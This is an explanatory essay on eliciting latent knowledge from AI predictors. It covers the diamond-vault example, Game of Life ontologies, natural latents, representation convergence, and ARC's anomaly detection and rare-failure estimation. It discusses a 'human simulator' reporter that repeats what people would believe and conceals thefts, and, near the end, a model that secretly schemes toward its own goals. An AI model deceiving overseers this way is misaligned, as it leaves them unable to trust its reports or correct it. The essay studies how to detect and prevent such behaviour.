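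The AI's concepts may instead be higher-level. It might make long-term predictions from unfamiliar laws about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. It might forecast a wave of thefts without representing whether a particular guard has taken a bribe. We should be able to translate its laws into predictions about individuals, and the AI should be good at predicting what those individuals say. But a reporter that only predicted what the guard would say could repeat the guard's lies.

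Christiano and colleagues worry most, by far, about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognize the model's concepts as abstractions of any kind. The model might mix beliefs about the world with habits of thought, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no levels of abstraction. In an invented example, one of its variables might rise with humidity, fall when a guard yawns, and matter only in combination with 300 others. People wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for in such a model, whereas if it reasoned about atoms, they would at least know that a diamond is made of them and could look for the right arrangement.

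Christiano and colleagues use large language models as their example from real systems. In 2021, researchers could recognize some of the structures inside these models, but there were many they could not. Christiano and colleagues thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to identify. They also thought some of the models' thinking might be quite alien, with no short explanation, and that this might get worse as models surpassed people. If so, it would become harder to tell whether a model's words expressed its own beliefs or a prediction of what a person would say.

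They were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty ontology identification accounted for, and suggested it might be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues work through one precise case in John Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical world made of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

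The people in this example can't see individual cells. They see only how many are alive in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain the changing counts with seven kinds of object:

| Object | Size in cells | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active objects, on 10% of steps |
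| A | 4 | Stays still | Active objects, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active objects, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active objects, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active objects, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line | Active objects, on 0.1% of steps |

The familiar objects are patterns of cells. An A is four live cells in a square. Each has three live neighbours, so it survives, and no dead cell touches more than two of them, so none comes alive. A D is a glider, a group of five live cells that changes shape and, after four steps, regains its original shape one cell further along the diagonal. Nothing in the rules is random, so the percentages in the table reflect only what people can't see.

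The predictor models the world as a grid of cells. It assigns a probability to each complete history of the grid that obeys the rules, discards those that don't match the counts so far, and uses the rest to forecast future counts.

Suppose someone asks how likely a certain region is to contain a D at step 50. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that step. The human simulator uses only the counts from each history and works out what people would infer from them. If another arrangement of cells produced the same counts as a passing D, the direct translator would correctly answer that there was no D, but the human simulator would answer that there was.

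We know exactly what the honest answer is here, but training could still produce the wrong reporter. The direct translator has to store the cells that make up each object, while the human simulator has to store people's rules for how objects behave. For a D, either description takes about a line. But an object of a million cells would add about a million positions to the direct translator, while people might still describe it as "size 1,000,000, moves in a straight line". Christiano and colleagues argue that if the objects are large enough, the direct translator could be more complex than the human simulator and also slower, since it has to check every cell. A penalty on complexity or computation would then favour the human simulator, which is the dishonest reporter.

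People who adopted the predictor's picture would be in a better position. With the rules and a computer to run them, they could watch for small groups of cells that drift diagonally and would soon find the glider. Working out the rules from the counts would probably have taken much longer. "Active" would be harder to translate, because people use it for anything confusing and no single pattern of cells corresponds to it.

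### Recognizing a correspondence

Christiano and colleagues extend this hope to our own world. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the simulation into video of us walking around and talking. Discovering the simulation's rules through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could study each step as it ran and look for the parts that corresponded to familiar things. The true correspondence might be obviously correct once someone found it, and the whole process might take only a few years.

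If people could recognize the right correspondence, they could use that ability to train a reporter. Scientists would no longer have to make discoveries as fast as gradient descent does, because they would only have to understand a model that already existed.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the Jacobian counterexample. But mathematicians had long agreed on what would count as a counterexample, whereas nobody has stated what makes a correspondence correct. Christiano and colleagues suggest combining two links, one from the predictor's model of the world to reality and another from reality to the human model. They have no precise way to define either link, or even to explain why the combined function should exist.

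Eliciting Latent Knowledge therefore requires a description of how people would recognize the right answer for any Bayes net, or any other model the breaker proposes, even if it seems they could do so easily. The owners wouldn't have time to follow this procedure, but a team of people, or a debate, would have to be able to follow it given enough time. Without it, people and their assistants would still have a model that forecasts well and be unsure how to ask it about the diamond. They could label some cases, but an ordinary search for a reporter that fits the labels might again produce a human simulator.

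People could test a proposed correspondence by checking it against the footage, but the human simulator would always pass because it bases its answers on the footage.

They could also change the situation slightly and see whether the answers change sensibly. Suppose a thief has removed the diamond and perfectly forged the camera's picture. If the forgery had been a little clumsier, people would have spotted it, so the human simulator would switch from "here" to "gone" even though the diamond was gone in both cases. The direct translator would answer "gone" both times. But to make the forgery clumsier inside the model, people need to know which of its variables describe the forgery, and that is part of the correspondence they are trying to find.

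### Concepts that two minds must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use mathematics to study when a correspondence exists. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable, *A*, is a function of Bob's variable, *B*, whatever *B* is. In the vault, Alice could stand for the people, Bob for the predictor, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ for the footage from two cameras.

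The answer depends on two conditions:

- Mediation: a hidden variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common. For Bob's variable, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *B*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *B*).
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out the hidden variable. For Alice's variable, *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

If *B* satisfies mediation and *A* satisfies redundancy, then *B* determines *A*. Once we know *B*, the two cameras are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But these both equal *A*, and two independent quantities can't always be equal unless both are constant, so *A* can't vary once *B* is known.

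Alice can't get the same guarantee without redundancy. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his hidden variable, since each satisfies mediation. For *A* to be a function of whichever variable he uses, Alice must be able to work it out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no further information about those of a distant one.

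This is encouraging because it requires little of Bob. Even if a predictor reasons with a messy set of variables, a redundant human concept will be some function of them, provided that together they account for everything the observables share. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to people's goals, which concern hidden variables in their own picture of the world, such as whether the diamond is safe, rather than the state of every particle.

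However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation of what the owners most need to know, which is whether the diamond is really there. Either camera reveals whether there appears to be a diamond, so the predictor must represent that appearance in some form. But a thief who fools both cameras leaves the same footage as a safe diamond would, so the diamond's actual presence can't be determined from either camera and fails the redundancy condition. With the cameras as observables, the theorem therefore guarantees a translation of what the human simulator reports, but not of what the direct translator reports.

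The owners could choose other observables. Stealing the diamond changes the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the thief's bag, and either change alone might reveal the theft. But the people and the predictor would then have to make the same predictions about pedestals and bags, and the predictor only learned to forecast footage.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately, which covers most interesting cases. It limits how uncertain someone who knows *B* can be about *A*, on average. Suppose a perfect forgery hides a theft in one of every 1,000 cases in which a camera shows the diamond. The camera leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, compared with one bit for a coin toss. The approximate guarantee could hold with an error that small even if the translation were wrong about every hidden theft.

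Whether the predictions are identical also matters. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents make almost the same predictions, but their natural latents don't contain approximately the same information. Imitative generalization might bring people's forecasts very close to the predictor's, but it wouldn't make them identical.

Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof and calls the question open. *A summary of Condensation* describes a related theory that also gives conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same hidden variables.

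Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, it might be too complicated to find, since the theorem places no limit on its complexity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

### Whether trained models share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Researchers also find many recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes join parts of different networks.

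Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. If that were true, and human concepts were converging on the same model of reality, severe mismatches might become rarer as AI improved.

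Later measurements support a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores can rise just because networks get deeper or wider. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. For example, a picture model and a text model might both place "diamond" near "ring" and "jewel" but arrange everything else differently. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these neighbour relationships from distances at both small and large scales, and argues that models share structure more than geometry.

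Even complete agreement between models would leave what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose every model groups real diamonds with perfect fakes. Their agreement doesn't show whether the group means "diamond" or "diamond or perfect fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared concept. It suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

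Current models also learn mostly from material that people produced. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on objective reality. In that case, we can infer little from agreement among today's models about a predictor that has learned physics nobody knows. Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess network whose deeper layers matched human concepts less well than its earlier layers did, which is some reason for caution.

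### Inventing words for a model's concepts

When one group of people has a concept that another lacks, it can explain the concept and give it a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed doing the same with AI. They argued that people need new words for machine concepts they lack, and that machines need new words for human concepts. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controlled the length of its answers.

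A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained only the numbers in the model that represented the new word. The researchers then asked the model to explain the word. To check an explanation, they gave it to the model in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some of the model's synonyms did, even though people saw no apparent connection between them and the word's meaning.

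Those synonyms show how people could use a word successfully without sharing the model's understanding of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns, citing earlier work by Hewitt and colleagues, that an explanation can be intuitive and fit a model's observed behaviour without fully representing its internal computations. It also asks whether researchers should expect a single correct description of a mechanism or accept several.

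New words could make a strange ontology easier for the vault's owners to discuss. If people learned to recognize one of the predictor's states and called it "brell", they might use the word to forecast the footage, much as grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves. But they would still need to know whether the diamond is gone when the predictor represents brell, and they couldn't learn that from the name alone. They could also train a new word on examples of tampering, but only examples they had already recognized.

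### Using a translation without writing it down

The owners may not need to know the correspondence if they can use the fact that it exists. Lang and Forré (2025) take this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to learn what people value from ratings they give under false beliefs. They describe an event by the strength of each of its features, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of those strengths. A person rates the event using the strengths they believe the features have, which may differ from the real ones.

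One of their examples, illustrated here with invented scores, concerns computer code. Suppose valid code earns 2 points and a security flaw subtracts 5. A reviewer notices the flaw in one valid program and gives it −3, but misses the flaw in another and gives it 2. If we know what the reviewer believed each time, we can compare the two scores to learn that a flaw lowers the score by 5, then correct the second program's score to −3. If the reviewer had never noticed a flaw, the ratings would have been equally consistent with a person who liked flaws.

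To apply this to a real AI, Lang and Forré use the model's internal quantities as the features. They need a linear ontology translation, a function that computes each human feature as a weighted sum of those quantities. The function must give the right features for what really happened, and it must give people's mistaken beliefs when developers apply it to a second model that represents what people believe. The theory requires only that such a function exists. Nobody has to write it down, because developers can learn how much each quantity is worth directly from people's ratings.

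This avoids the difficulty of recognizing the right correspondence, but it depends heavily on the second model. If that model detected a theft that people had missed, people's high rating would teach the system that thefts are good. The developers would therefore want something like ARC's human simulator, which would reproduce people's mistakes so that the developers could correct for them. Lang and Forré consider this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version of it from partway through training, which might miss the same things people do.

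They also assume that the main model is extremely capable and that human concepts are weighted sums of its internal values. Interpretability research has found many concepts that fit this description at least roughly, but a messy mismatch could include human concepts that don't fit it. People also still have to recognize every kind of problem at least some of the time. If nobody ever recognized the transistor attack or anything with the same bad features, their ratings wouldn't show that it was bad.

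### Explanations for machines to use

ARC has since moved toward explanations that people might never understand. According to a summary of its post *Competing with sampling*, most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can follow, while ARC wants complete explanations that an algorithm can use, even if they are as large and incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

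In the vault, the owners could collect cases in which they were confident that the diamond was safe, and have an algorithm explain why the predictor forecast footage of a diamond. The explanation would include the diamond being there and the camera working, though perhaps in terms nobody could read. For a new plan, the algorithm would check whether the same explanation accounted for the forecast. If the predictor forecast footage of a diamond because of corrupted memory, the explanation wouldn't account for it, and the owners could reject the plan without having to find the predictor's concept of a diamond.

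The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as a way to determine whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", and lists it as an optional part of the agenda. The method would make errors of its own. An ingenious but honest way of stopping a thief might also need a new explanation, so the owners could reject good plans. And if the trusted cases included a hidden theft, the algorithm might treat that kind of theft as normal.

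A more central aim is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Developers can run a model many times and count the failures, but if it fails once in a billion runs, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Knowing how a process works can make such an estimate much less work. For example, we can calculate that the chance of 30 fair coins all landing heads is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, without tossing any coins.

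ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given enough advice about a neural network's structure, an algorithm that reasons from that structure can estimate the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton explains that ARC moved from experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

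That work produced a clear success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, with many units in each layer. The method doesn't run the networks on random inputs, and the paper shows in theory and in experiments that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. But these networks haven't been trained, so they have no latent knowledge. A trained predictor's weights encode what it has learned, and ARC's algorithms would need to find and use that structure.

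Finding such an explanation may be the hardest part. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a model that schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. An explanation has limited room, so it has to leave out countless details that don't affect the model's performance. But it also has to cover the scheming reliably, even though the scheming doesn't help the model perform well, and the commenter couldn't see how to achieve both. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though they might not be more comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months finding out how far it can go.
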